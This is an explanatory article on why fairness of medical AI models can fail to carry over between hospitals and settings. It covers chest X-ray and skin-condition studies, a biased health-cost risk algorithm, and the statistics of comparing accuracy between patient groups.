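Almost all of the new gap came from women's larger loss, so a developer doing more work on fairness at Stanford would have had nothing left to correct. The unequal effect of the move also accounted for a significant part of the gap for the other labels and attributes. The split does not show why women lost more, and a hospital needs diagnosed X-rays from its own patients to calculate it.

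### Choosing a model without data from the new hospital

Developers usually have to pick a model before they have data from the new hospital. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing one using only data from the home hospital. They considered models whose AUROC was close to that of the best standard model, and measured how far the chosen model's gap between groups in the new dataset exceeded the smallest available. They tested 42 settings: all 16 combinations at Stanford, eight each in the NIH, Alicante and Hanoi data, which don't include race, and two in SIIM, which labels only collapsed lungs.

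Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about patients' age, sex or race led, on average, to smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, DANN, which tries to remove this information, had the smallest gaps at other hospitals.

A likely reason is that two errors can cancel and leave a small gap at the home hospital. Suppose X-rays of older patients are harder to read there, so a model that ignores age misses 28% of illnesses in older patients and 20% in younger ones. A second model has learned to raise its risk estimate when a patient looks old, which lowers the 28% to 20% and closes the gap. At a new hospital with better equipment, X-rays of older patients are no harder to read, so the first model misses 20% in both groups. The second still raises its estimates for older patients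 and misses only 12% of their illnesses, which creates a gap of eight points. If older patients' X-rays had been harder to read at both hospitals, the second model would have been fairer at both, so the rule can only work on average. Another reason is that the smallest of many measured gaps is often small partly by chance.

The paper's statistics overstate how certain the advantage is. The P value for the comparison between the two rules is about 10⁻⁹³, but with 42 results for each rule, the test cannot give a value below about 10⁻²⁴. The researchers apparently applied it to 1,000 random resamples of the results. If so, more resamples would have made the P value even smaller. The 42 settings also share models and patients, so they are not independent.

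### Whether to remove demographic information

Some demographic information is medically relevant. Sex, for example, affects breast cancer risk, and a model would make worse predictions without it. Yang and colleagues suggest that in such cases a model should rely on the attribute as much as its true effect on the disease justifies. For the labels they studied, race might affect disease indirectly, for instance through poverty, and this effect may differ between places.

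Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, argue that removing all demographic information is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness. They distinguish two goals. The first is to make the features follow the same distribution in every group, which forces the model to flag the same share of each. If 31% of men and 21% of women have fluid in their lungs, and the model flags a share f of both, it must be wrong about at least |31% − f| of the men and |f − 21%| of the women, so the two error rates sum to at least 10% whatever f is. The second is to match the groups' feature distributions separately among ill and healthy patients, which gives equalized odds and allows the model to flag more men than women.

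They tested both on CheXpert, after removing half of the X-rays of women with the disease to widen the difference between the sexes. The table gives results for fluid in the lungs. "Sex AUROC" is the best score any of several classifiers reached when predicting a patient's sex from the features. The calibration gap is the difference between the sexes in how far the average predicted risk was from the true rate.

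| Training | Disease AUROC | Sex AUROC | Gap in error rates (points) | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.84 | 0.98 | 10.2 | 1.3 |
| Features matched overall | 0.83 | 0.62 | 4.8 | 10.1 |
| Features matched among ill and healthy | 0.83 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 7.2 |

Matching women's and men's features separately among ill and healthy patients almost eliminated the gap in error rates and barely affected the disease AUROC. But the model then overestimated women's risk by 5.0 points on average and underestimated men's by 2.3. Matching the features overall left larger gaps in both error rates and calibration. Overall matching was much more harmful on a Dutch census dataset, where it raised the gap in error rates from 5 to 31 points. If one group's illnesses tend to be more severe, separate matching can also give mild cases in one group the same features as severe cases in the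 other.

These results also change the interpretation of DANN's success. When Parikh and colleagues trained models with DANN and CDANN, other classifiers could still identify a patient's sex with an AUROC of about 0.95. They also found that complex classifiers often recovered information that a linear one missed, and the 2024 study had used only a linear one. The models that seemed to encode the least demographic information in that study may therefore have contained plenty that a linear classifier couldn't detect. Parikh and colleagues suspect that such methods help by weakening an unnecessarily strong encoding, which they agree can be worthwhile.

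Their CheXpert test did not involve a new hospital, so it does not contradict the finding that models with less encoding were fairer after a move. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. They prove that fair representation learning has fundamental limits when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, and argue that its value when the distributions differ depends on the kind of bias in the dataset. In theory, if a move changes only the disease rates within groups, features matched across groups separately for ill and healthy patients stay matched, while features matched only across groups as a whole do not.

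### Models trained on X-rays and written reports

Newer medical models, called vision-language models, learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without separate disease labels. To diagnose pneumonia, for instance, such a model compares the image with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, which was trained on the Boston data, and found similar results with a second model.

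On 666 X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists or better, but its rates of missed diagnoses differed more between patient groups than theirs did. The gap between white and Black patients is uncertain, because only about 5% of images in CheXpert, the full Stanford dataset, come from Black patients. That would be about 36 images in the test set if it has the same mix. In the much larger Boston dataset, the model wrongly declared ill patients healthy more often if they were female, Black or aged 18 to 40. Groups with more missed illnesses had fewer false alarms, as one would expect if the model generally gave these groups lower estimates of illness rather than just reading their X-rays less accurately.

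Yang, Liu and colleagues examined 48 findings that the model could detect reasonably well in X-rays from Alicante. The rate of missed findings differed by more than 5 percentage points between the sexes for 31 of them, and by more than 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults for 45. Some of these findings appear in little more than 100 images, so a few patients can produce a very large gap. Adding the patient's group to the sentence, as in "The female patient has pneumonia", reduced the gaps for some conditions but not for pneumonia.

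The study also compared CheXzero with a model trained on disease labels. For "no finding", the two had almost the same AUROC on Boston images, 0.85 and 0.84. CheXzero had smaller fairness gaps there, but generally larger ones on the four outside datasets. A hospital that compared the two models only on the Boston data would have picked the one that was usually less fair elsewhere.

Models that learn from reports can still rely on other shortcuts. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six vision-language models on patients with a collapsed lung. All six did worse when the image contained no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Patients without a drain often have not been treated yet, so the models do worst on the patients for whom a diagnosis would be most useful.

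Models that write whole reports can have small gaps between groups because their reports are poor overall. *FairLLaVA* (2026) found that several of these models, including Google's MedGemma, had small gaps on the Boston data but wrote substantially worse reports overall than the best models. The paper's training method reduced the gaps of a strong model while keeping report quality comparable.

### How little is known about systems in use

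*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* (Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 studies on medical imaging AI and related systems in the United States. Several reported more missed diagnoses or lower accuracy for Black and Hispanic patients. The researchers could not calculate an average gap because the studies differed too much and too often lacked figures by race. The evidence is also weaker than the number of studies suggests, because few of them measured an imaging model's performance by race. Some are general reviews, and others concern sepsis prediction or waiting times in children's emergency care, although the review's exclusion criteria rule out non-imaging and paediatric studies. The review is reasonable evidence that racial gaps occur, but it does not show how common or large they are.

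Performance figures for demographic groups are particularly scarce for commercial products. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) found 545 studies that tested 252 radiology products. Only 77 studies gave both the number of patients and the product's performance for groups defined by age, sex or race, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. More recent studies were not clearly more likely to report performance by group.

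Without results for each group, a good overall result can hide a very poor one for some patients. One widely tested product for chest X-rays finds 84% of cases on average, so it misses 16 of every 100 ill patients. If 47 of the 100 are women, all 16 missed patients could be women, and the product would find only 31 of the 47 (66%). If a group makes up 14 of the 100, the product could miss every case in it. Many studies are also too small to measure performance for each group. Walston and colleagues estimate that a typical test of tuberculosis detection, where 10% of patients have the disease, needs about 1,400 patients of each sex. They judged that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets were probably too small.

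Even with complete figures, which product looks fairest may depend on the measure used. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* analysed nine models from a competition to grade lung damage from COVID-19. The winner was the only one whose agreement with radiologists did not differ significantly between groups, but the runner-up had no detectable bias by two measures based on error rates.

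## A skin-condition model moved from the United States to Colombia

The X-ray researchers could tell which group lost most when a model moved, but not which change in the data caused the loss. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) developed a test to look for the cause and applied it to a model that recognises skin conditions.

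The model was trained on 12,024 adult cases from a US teledermatology service, where doctors diagnose patients remotely. Each case consists of one to six photographs and the patient's age and sex. The model classifies each case as one of 26 common conditions or "other", and its answer counts as correct if the right condition is among its top three predictions. The researchers trained ten copies of the model and averaged their results on 1,924 other US cases and 1,843 cases from Colombia. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for adults.

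| Age | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5 | 81.9 |
| 30–44 | 88.4 | 80.2 |
| 45–64 | 88.9 | 74.7 |
| 65–89 | 87.8 | 69.0 |

In the US, the largest gap between age groups was 1.05 points, so a developer could reasonably have called the model fair across age groups. In Colombia, it was 12.86 points. Only 226 of the Colombian patients were 65 or over, so chance could explain a few of these points, but not most. The gap between men and women was about one point in both countries. The gap between skin types also changed little, from 6 points to 5.5, though few patients had the darkest skin.

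A different mix of ages cannot explain the drop. Accuracy in the US was almost equal across age groups, so any mix of them would have left the average near 88%, but the average for Colombian adults was 77%. (The Colombian data also include 544 children. The model was correct for 85% of them, more than for any adult group, although it had trained only on adults.)

### Conditions for fairness to carry over

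Schrouff and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A is a patient's age and sex, Y is the skin condition and X is the photographs. An arrow runs from A to Y because some conditions are more common in older people. Arrows also run from A and Y to X because age and disease affect how skin looks. The researchers add a variable S for the place. An arrow from S to another variable means that this variable differs between the two places even among cases where its other causes are the same.

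The graph shows which properties of a model will still hold after the model is moved. In the table, V is the model's inputs, which here are the photographs, age and sex. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and ∣ means "given".

| What stays the same | Sufficient condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate for given inputs | Y ⊥ S ∣ V | People with the same photographs, age and sex are equally likely to have each condition in both places |
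| Demographic parity gap | V ⊥ S ∣ A | Within each group, the inputs follow the same distribution in both places |
| Equalized odds gap | V ⊥ S ∣ Y, A | Among people in the same group with the same condition, the inputs follow the same distribution in both places |

If Colombian patients were older than US patients but otherwise the same, all three conditions would hold for this model. If some skin conditions were also more common in Colombia at a given age, only the third would be sure to hold. If a given skin condition also looked different in the photographs, all three could fail.

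None of the three guarantees that the accuracy gap between age groups stays the same, because accuracy also depends on which conditions people have. Suppose the model recognises 95% of eczema cases and 65% of cases of sun-damaged skin at every age. If 80% of older patients have eczema and the rest have sun damage, the model is correct for 89% of them. If only 40% have eczema, it is correct for 77%. A 12-point gap could therefore open between older and younger patients even though equalized odds still holds.

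### Testing what changed

A condition's rate can differ between the two countries simply because their patients differ in age, so comparing the rates directly would not show which arrows S has. Suppose a condition affects 10% of people under 45 and 30% of older people in both countries. If 60% of US patients and 40% of Colombian patients are under 45, the condition affects 18% of US patients and 22% of Colombian patients. Giving the two age groups equal weight within each country makes the rate 20% in both. If a difference remained after this balancing, the place would have its own effect on the condition, and the graph would need an arrow from S to Y.

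The researchers' test works the same way for any variable:

1. Train a classifier to guess which country a case comes from, using only the causes of the variable.
2. Use its probabilities to weight the cases so that the causes are distributed alike in both countries. (The researchers capped the weights at 10, so that a few unusual cases could not dominate.)
3. Compare the weighted averages of the variable with a t-test, and repeat this on random resamples.

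Photographs have too many pixels to compare one by one, so the researchers compared the 27 scores that a skin model produces from them.

The researchers first tried the test on cases where they knew the answer. When they compared US data with other US data, it reported a change 2% to 8.5% of the time, close to the 5% rate of false alarms they had allowed for. When they removed some of the younger acne patients, it correctly found changes in age and in acne, but not in the photographs.

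The US and Colombian data differed in every variable. The median age was 40 in the US data and 44 in the Colombian data. After balancing for age and sex, three of the 27 skin conditions still differed in frequency. Among women over 65, for example, eczema and psoriasis were more common in the US data, and actinic keratosis, a form of sun damage, was more common in the Colombian data. After balancing for skin condition as well, the photographs still differed. For older women with seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, the median case had three photographs in the US data and five in the Colombian data. S therefore had an arrow to every variable, and none of the three conditions held.

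The test detects that something changed, but it doesn't measure how much each change contributed to the age gap. Accuracy on seborrhoeic keratosis rose with age in Colombia but not in the US, so the different mix of conditions cannot be the whole explanation. Schrouff and colleagues also tested the model on 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. There, 25 of the 27 conditions differed in frequency, and the gap between the youngest and oldest adults was 21 points.

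Adding these Australian cases roughly doubled the training data but did not make the model fairer in Colombia. When only the model's top prediction counted, the largest gap between Colombian age groups was 11.5 points before and 11.4 points after.

### From general to cardiac intensive care

Fairness can also fail to carry over between units of a single hospital. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on patients in the general intensive care units of a Boston hospital and applied it to 10,442 patients in the hospital's two cardiac units. The model used data from the first 24 hours to predict whether a patient would stay for more than three days.

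Accuracy was slightly higher in the cardiac units than in the general units, at 79.7% compared with 78.6%, but the gap between the sexes grew from about 1 percentage point to 2.7. The largest gap between age groups stayed at about 7 points, although the order of the groups changed. Accuracy for patients under 30 fell from 84.0% in the general units to 82.5% in the cardiac units, while accuracy for those aged 45 to 64 rose from 78.8% to 83.2%.

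The test found that patients in the two kinds of unit differed in age, sex, earlier illnesses and treatments. It found no further change in laboratory results or length of stay, but this is weak evidence that they were the same. A classifier could distinguish the two kinds of unit with 87% accuracy from those four factors, so few patients were comparable and the test could easily have missed a change.

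The researchers then tried a standard remedy, using data from the general units to adjust the model's predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups. This reduced the accuracy gap in those units from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment widened the gap from 7 points to 11.4 and increased the violation of equalized odds, measured as an average difference in rates, from 0.05 to 0.16. The adjustment probably corrected for age differences specific to the general units.

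Schrouff and colleagues concluded that fairness training in one place is guaranteed to carry over to another only in special cases, mainly when only the mix of groups changes. Another proposed method keeps only the inputs that satisfy the conditions in the table, which would leave no inputs in either of their cases. They recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will be used, so that developers can run the test before choosing a remedy. They also suggest choosing tasks where unfairness would do less harm, such as outlining a lesion instead of diagnosing it, and running the model alongside doctors before it influences any decisions.

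### When equalized odds makes a model robust

Equalized odds does protect against a narrower kind of shift. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, consider diseases that leave signs in an image, such as pneumonia in a chest X-ray. The patient's sex also affects the image. In the shifts they study, only the association between sex and disease varies from place to place. The share of people who are ill stays the same, as do the images of ill women, ill men, healthy women and healthy men.

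A model's average loss is then the sum, over ill and healthy people, of

P(y) × [P(woman | y) × loss for women with y + P(man | y) × loss for men with y]

where y is the person's true state. If equalized odds holds, women and men with the same y have the same loss, so their shares make no difference, as with the mix of patients in the clinic. (Makar and D'Amour use a strict version, which requires the predicted probabilities to follow the same distribution, not just equal error rates at one threshold.) When the loss is simply the error rate, a stable loss also implies equalized odds. One shift in the family makes every ill patient a woman and another makes every ill patient a man, so a model whose error rate never changes must miss the same share of both.

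Makar and D'Amour also prove that the most accurate model with a stable loss relies only on the signs of disease and satisfies equalized odds. It will usually be less accurate in the original hospital than a model that also uses sex, but that advantage can disappear at a new hospital. If pneumonia is more common among women, the best stable model will flag more women and so violate demographic parity.

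The proof about the best model requires that the signs of disease can be separated from the effects of sex. Makar and D'Amour give age as a counterexample, since heart conditions look very different in the electrocardiograms of children and adults. Skin conditions may also look different on older skin. The photographs from Colombia also differed from those from the United States even among patients with the same condition, age and sex, which the family of shifts excludes.

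One experiment used chest X-rays from CheXpert, skewed so that 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. Standard training gave the best results on test data with the same skew, but performance fell quickly as the association between sex and pneumonia weakened or reversed. Across the models compared, loss was more stable for those closer to equalized odds, but not for those closer to demographic parity.

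The best method for achieving equalized odds did not enforce it directly. The direct method, which Parikh and colleagues also tested, matches men's and women's features separately among ill and healthy patients. But the network trained on batches of 64 images, and with 30% of patients ill and only a tenth of those men, a typical batch contained two ill men. The better method first weights each image by

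P(y) × P(sex) / P(y, sex)

which makes sex and pneumonia unrelated in the weighted data. An ill man counts as 6.6 patients and an ill woman as 0.38. The method can then match the features of all men and all women at once. If the weights become too extreme, however, this method also becomes unstable.

### Limits on how unfair a model can become

A developer who does not know exactly how the data will change may still be able to limit how much they change. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, calculated how large a fairness gap can become within such limits. If the only change is how common the outcome is in each of two groups, equalized odds is unaffected, and for demographic parity

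gap in the target ≤ gap in the source + sum over both groups of B × |true-positive rate − false-positive rate|

where B is the largest possible change in the group's outcome rate. Take the income model from the census example, which flags 70% of high earners and 10% of everyone else. If the share of high earners in each group can change by at most 5 points, the gap can grow by at most 0.05 × 60 + 0.05 × 60 = 6 points. It reaches this limit only if the two groups move in opposite directions. A more accurate model has a larger difference between the two rates, so its demographic parity is more fragile.

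For covariate shift, the bound depends on how unevenly the frequencies of different inputs change:

gap in the target ≤ gap in the source + sum over both groups of √(β(1 − β) × variance of w)

Here β is the share of the group that the model flags, and w is how common an input is in the target divided by how common it is in the source. The bound can be larger than any change that could actually occur. Suppose the model flags 30% of a group, and half of the group's members become 20% more common and the other half 20% less common. The variance of w is 0.04, so the bound allows for a change of 9 points. But even if everyone the model flags is in the growing half, the flagged share rises only from 30% to 36%.

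Chen and colleagues compared the bounds with US census data, which only roughly satisfy the bounds' assumptions. Between 2014 and 2018, the demographic parity gap stayed below the bound for changing outcome rates and was similar to it in size. For moves between states, the covariate shift bound was useful only for some of the thresholds they tried. They also warn that developers cannot simply add the two bounds when both kinds of shift occur, as in Colombia.

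*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) presents an audit for changes in the inputs. It keeps each person's group and outcome fixed, lets their other data change by a limited distance, and computes the largest gap between groups that could result. Suppose a lender's model approves 50% of men and 47% of women. 4% of men are just below the approval threshold, and 3% of women are just above it. If the allowed change is large enough to move these people across the threshold, the model could approve 54% of men and 44% of women, so the worst-case gap is 10 points instead of 3.

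The audit can also limit the average change across everyone, so some people may change a lot if others change little. The algorithm then starts with the people whose decisions add most to the gap for the smallest change. This makes small groups vulnerable. If 50 of 1,000 applicants are women, reversing the decision for one woman changes the women's approval rate by 2 points, while reversing it for one man changes the men's rate by about 0.1 points.

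Ehyaei and colleagues tested this on applications for home equity credit. They trained 10,000 models on random samples of 1,000 applications each, and the worst-case gap they computed from a sample was usually larger than the model's gap on the full dataset. Because the samples came from that dataset, the experiment shows that the audit can guard against sampling error, but it doesn't show that the audit would have predicted a gap like the one in Colombia. An auditor also has to decide how much change to allow, and a limit that is too small gives false reassurance.

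### Adding synthetic images

Developers who have few images of a group can also generate more. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) did this in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, using diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images. They trained one on US skin photographs with diagnoses and on unlabelled photographs from the US, Australia and Colombia. They then generated images of particular conditions in particular groups, so that the groups were equally common and each condition stayed as common as before. They trained the final classifier on 75% synthetic and 25% real images.

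In their hardest test, the researchers limited the US training data to at most 100 examples from one sex. Their classifier's detection rate for high-risk cases, such as melanoma, was 27.3% higher on US images and 63.5% higher on Australian images, in relative terms, than that of a classifier trained only on real images. The gap between the sexes on the Australian images was 7.5 times smaller.

These gains probably overstate what a typical developer could expect, because the researchers had deliberately worsened the shortage of data. They had also trained the diffusion model on unlabelled Australian photographs, which a developer may not have. In a similar test on chest X-rays, though, they trained it without images from the new hospital, and the gap between the sexes there still fell by 44.6%.

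The size of the improvement also depends on the comparison model. On microscope images of lymph nodes from a new hospital, a model trained with synthetic images and random colour changes was 48.5% more accurate than a model trained with neither, but only 3.2% more accurate than one trained with colour changes alone.

Dermatologists who examined 488 synthetic skin images considered half of them good enough for a diagnosis. Their first diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time, about the same as the 54% for other dermatologists on real photographs. Ktena and colleagues advise developers to keep collecting real images. A diffusion model trained on few examples of a condition in one group may depict it incorrectly, and the classifier could then make confident mistakes about real patients in that group.

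## A health-cost algorithm and the limits of comparing accuracy between groups

The skin model became unfair to older patients because the data changed when the model moved. A model can also be unfair on the data it was built for, even if it predicts the recorded outcome about equally well for every group. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented this in a commercial algorithm that US hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for extra care.

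### Equal costs, unequal illness

Care management programmes give people with complex health problems extra care through dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals rank patients by a risk score. The algorithm calculates this score from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, and does not use race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year.

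Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care in the coming year about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found almost no bias. Among patients with a median score, actual costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

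But Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure.

Both results can be true because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. For the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. Less of the money went on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on other barriers to care, such as transport, discrimination and low trust in doctors.

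To estimate the effect on places in the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the next patients to swap were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm would probably achieve a smaller increase, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict, and never replaced a Black patient with a sicker white one.

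### Changing the label

This is a case of label bias, in which the recorded label differs systematically from what the developers want to know. Cost was an understandable choice, since the programmes are partly meant to save money and, as Obermeyer explained in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, cost figures exist in many datasets and need no cleaning.

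The researchers then trained three models of their own in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
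| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, but the selected patients then accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. That drop matters to a hospital that mainly wants to save money.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the label to combine health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

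Doctors corrected much less of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random choice among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted illness would have given 26.9%.

Five years after the study, Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee, in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that many of the biased algorithms were still in use and that developers were still selling models that predict costs as if they predicted "health needs". Obermeyer proposed that public health programmes pay only for algorithms whose developers state exactly what they predict, and that the predictions be tested on independent data, overall and for each protected group. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, warns that hospitals are adopting AI faster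 than they are setting up the governance needed to detect inequity.

### Why robust training does not correct a wrong target

If the label is cost, a perfectly robust model predicts cost perfectly everywhere.

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a white patient and $1,500 for a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions then costs $8,000, and a Black patient with five costs $7,500. A model that predicts cost perfectly ranks the white patient first, although the Black patient is sicker. Reweighting the data does not change this ranking, because a Black patient given ten times the weight still costs $7,500. Group DRO does not change it either, because the loss is already zero for both groups.

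More accurate predictions can make the ranking worse. A cruder model might assume $1,940 per condition for everyone, roughly the average if 12% of patients are Black. It would rank the two patients correctly, predicting $7,760 for the white patient and $9,700 for the Black patient. But the prediction for the Black patient would be $2,200 too high, and training with group DRO would tend to reduce that error. If the claims contain enough information to tell the groups apart, such as the pattern of emergency visits, the model could learn to lower its predictions for Black patients and rank the two patients in the wrong order.

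Conversely, if Black patients gained equal access to care next year, the old model would underestimate their costs. That would be a failure of robustness, even though cost had become a better measure of need.

Fairness criteria have the same limitation if developers calculate them from the recorded label. Equalized odds for high costs requires the model to find the same share of *expensive* patients in each group. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note that a model can satisfy equalized odds or calibration and still preserve a bias already in the outcomes.

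### The best possible predictor

A gap in accuracy can likewise arise without any fault in the model. Pfohl and colleagues show this with the best possible predictor, also called the Bayes-optimal predictor. For every combination of inputs, it gives the exact share of people with those inputs who have the outcome:

f*(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

No model with the same inputs can do better, however much data it trains on. If the predictor has to answer "ill" or "well", it picks the likelier answer, so

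accuracy for a group = sum over x of (share of the group with inputs x) × (the larger of f*(x) and 1 − f*(x))

If people with the same inputs have the same risk, whatever their group, the second factor is the same for all groups. The first factor differs between groups if some have more people whose inputs leave the diagnosis in doubt.

Take two groups of 1,000 people and a single risk factor with four levels. At each level, the risk of disease is the same in both groups.

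| Level of the risk factor | Risk of disease | Best answer | Correct | People in group 1 | People in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Well | 90% | 100 | 400 |
| Fairly low | 40% | Well | 60% | 400 | 100 |
| Fairly high | 60% | Ill | 60% | 400 | 100 |
| High | 90% | Ill | 90% | 100 | 400 |

The best possible predictor is correct for 66% of group 1 and 84% of group 2. It misses 170 of the 500 ill people in group 1 (34%) and 80 of the 500 in group 2 (16%), and its false-positive rates are also 34% and 16%.

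Earlier, equalized odds conflicted with calibration because illness was more common in one group. Here half of each group is ill, but the error rates still differ because most of group 1 is in the middle of the range. With these inputs, a developer could close the gap in accuracy only by giving 180 more people in group 2 a wrong answer.

### Which measures hold in which case

Whether the best possible predictor satisfies a fairness measure depends on how the groups differ and on whether the predictor uses group membership. Pfohl and colleagues showed this using causal graphs like those in the skin study. In the table, "same meaning" is the criterion they call sufficiency, which requires people with the same score to have the same risk, whichever group they are in. "No" means that the best predictor is not guaranteed to have the property.

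| Difference between the groups | Same meaning, group not used | Same meaning, group used | Equalized odds, group not used | Equalized odds, group used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs differ, but not the risk at given inputs (covariate shift) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome rates differ, but not the inputs of people with a given outcome (label shift) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risk at given inputs differs (outcome shift) | No | Yes | No | No |
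| Inputs of people with a given outcome differ, but not outcome rates (presentation shift) | No | Yes | No | No |

The example with four levels belongs in the first row. In the second row, using group membership makes predictions more accurate but violates equalized odds. Suppose again that 80% of people with flu cough and 10% of people without it do. Half of the first group has flu, and a tenth of the second. A rule that flags everyone who coughs misses 20% of flu cases in both groups. But in the second group, 17 of every 100 people cough, and only 8 of those 17 (47%) have flu. A model that uses group membership will therefore flag nobody in that group, which reduces errors there from 11 to 10 per 100 people but misses every case of flu.

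That result depends on a cut-off of 50%, which is a strange choice if a missed case is much worse than a false alarm. But changing the cut-off does not restore the guarantee.

If groups differ in both inputs and risk, the answers are the same as in the table's last two rows. When the best predictor uses group membership, its scores always mean the same thing in every group, but equalized odds holds in only one of the table's eight combinations. Requiring equal error rates therefore usually rules out the most accurate predictions for each group.

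### Comparing groups at like inputs

Since unequal accuracy is often unavoidable, Pfohl and colleagues propose a second comparison alongside the usual one. It compares a group with the whole population, after weighting the population so that its inputs match the group's:

T = accuracy for the group − weighted accuracy for the population

Each person's weight is proportional to the chance that someone with their inputs belongs to the group. In the example, 100 of the 500 people at the low level are in group 1, so each of the 500 gets a weight of 0.2. At the fairly low level, 400 of the 500 are in group 1, so the weight is 0.8. The unweighted accuracy for the whole population is 75%, nine points above group 1's. The weighted accuracy is 66%, the same as group 1's, so T is zero and the difference in how the risk factor is distributed explains the whole gap.

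An auditor can also weight people by their outcomes or by the model's scores. Under label shift, matching on outcomes explains a gap if the model does not use group membership. Matching on scores tests whether the same score means the same risk in each group. All these weights lie between 0 and 1, so they do not need a cap like the one in the skin study.

Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on Californian census records. When the model predicted who earns more than $50,000, differences in inputs between racial and ethnic groups explained much of the difference in its performance, and adding race or ethnicity to the model helped only a little. When it predicted which people on low incomes have public health insurance, the inputs generally did not explain the differences in performance, and adding race or ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that people from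 different groups have different chances of being insured even when their recorded facts are the same, so a developer should look for missing information.

Comparing accuracy at like inputs can fail to reveal that a model is badly trained, a serious limitation that the researchers acknowledge. Suppose a badly trained model flags only people at the high level and predicts that everyone at the fairly high level is well. Accuracy falls from 66% to 58% in group 1 and from 84% to 82% in group 2. T is still zero, because the model treats people with the same inputs alike. The method therefore counts the whole 24-point gap as explained, although better training would remove six points of it.

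It is also of little use when the inputs almost identify a person's group, as X-rays can, because few people in different groups then have similar inputs. The weighted population consists almost entirely of the group itself, so T is close to zero whatever the cause of the gap.

### Patients missing from the data

Both comparisons can also fail because of selection bias, which occurs when the people in a dataset differ systematically from those the model is meant for. Hospital records, for example, leave out ill people who never reach a hospital.

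Consider 200 people from each of two groups, all with the same inputs, and half of them ill in each group. The records include 80% of the healthy people in both groups, 50% of the ill people in group 1 and 25% of those in group 2. (Pfohl and colleagues used these rates in a simulation.)

| | Ill, in the records | Well, in the records | Risk according to the records | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
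| Group 1 | 50 | 80 | 38% | 50% |
| Group 2 | 25 | 80 | 24% | 50% |

A model that uses group membership and fits the records perfectly will underestimate everyone's risk, and group 2's most of all. It will appear well calibrated on other records from the same hospital, because the same kinds of people are missing from them. Comparing the groups at similar inputs will falsely indicate that they differ in risk.

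Not all selection has this effect. If inclusion depends only on people's inputs or group, the best predictor that uses both remains correct for the full population. If it depends only on whether they are ill, the scores will be wrong, but a given score will still correspond to the same true risk in each group. For instance, if the records include 80% of ill people and 40% of healthy people in both groups, a true risk of 50% will appear as 67% in both. Selection causes more serious problems when inclusion depends on illness together with group or inputs.

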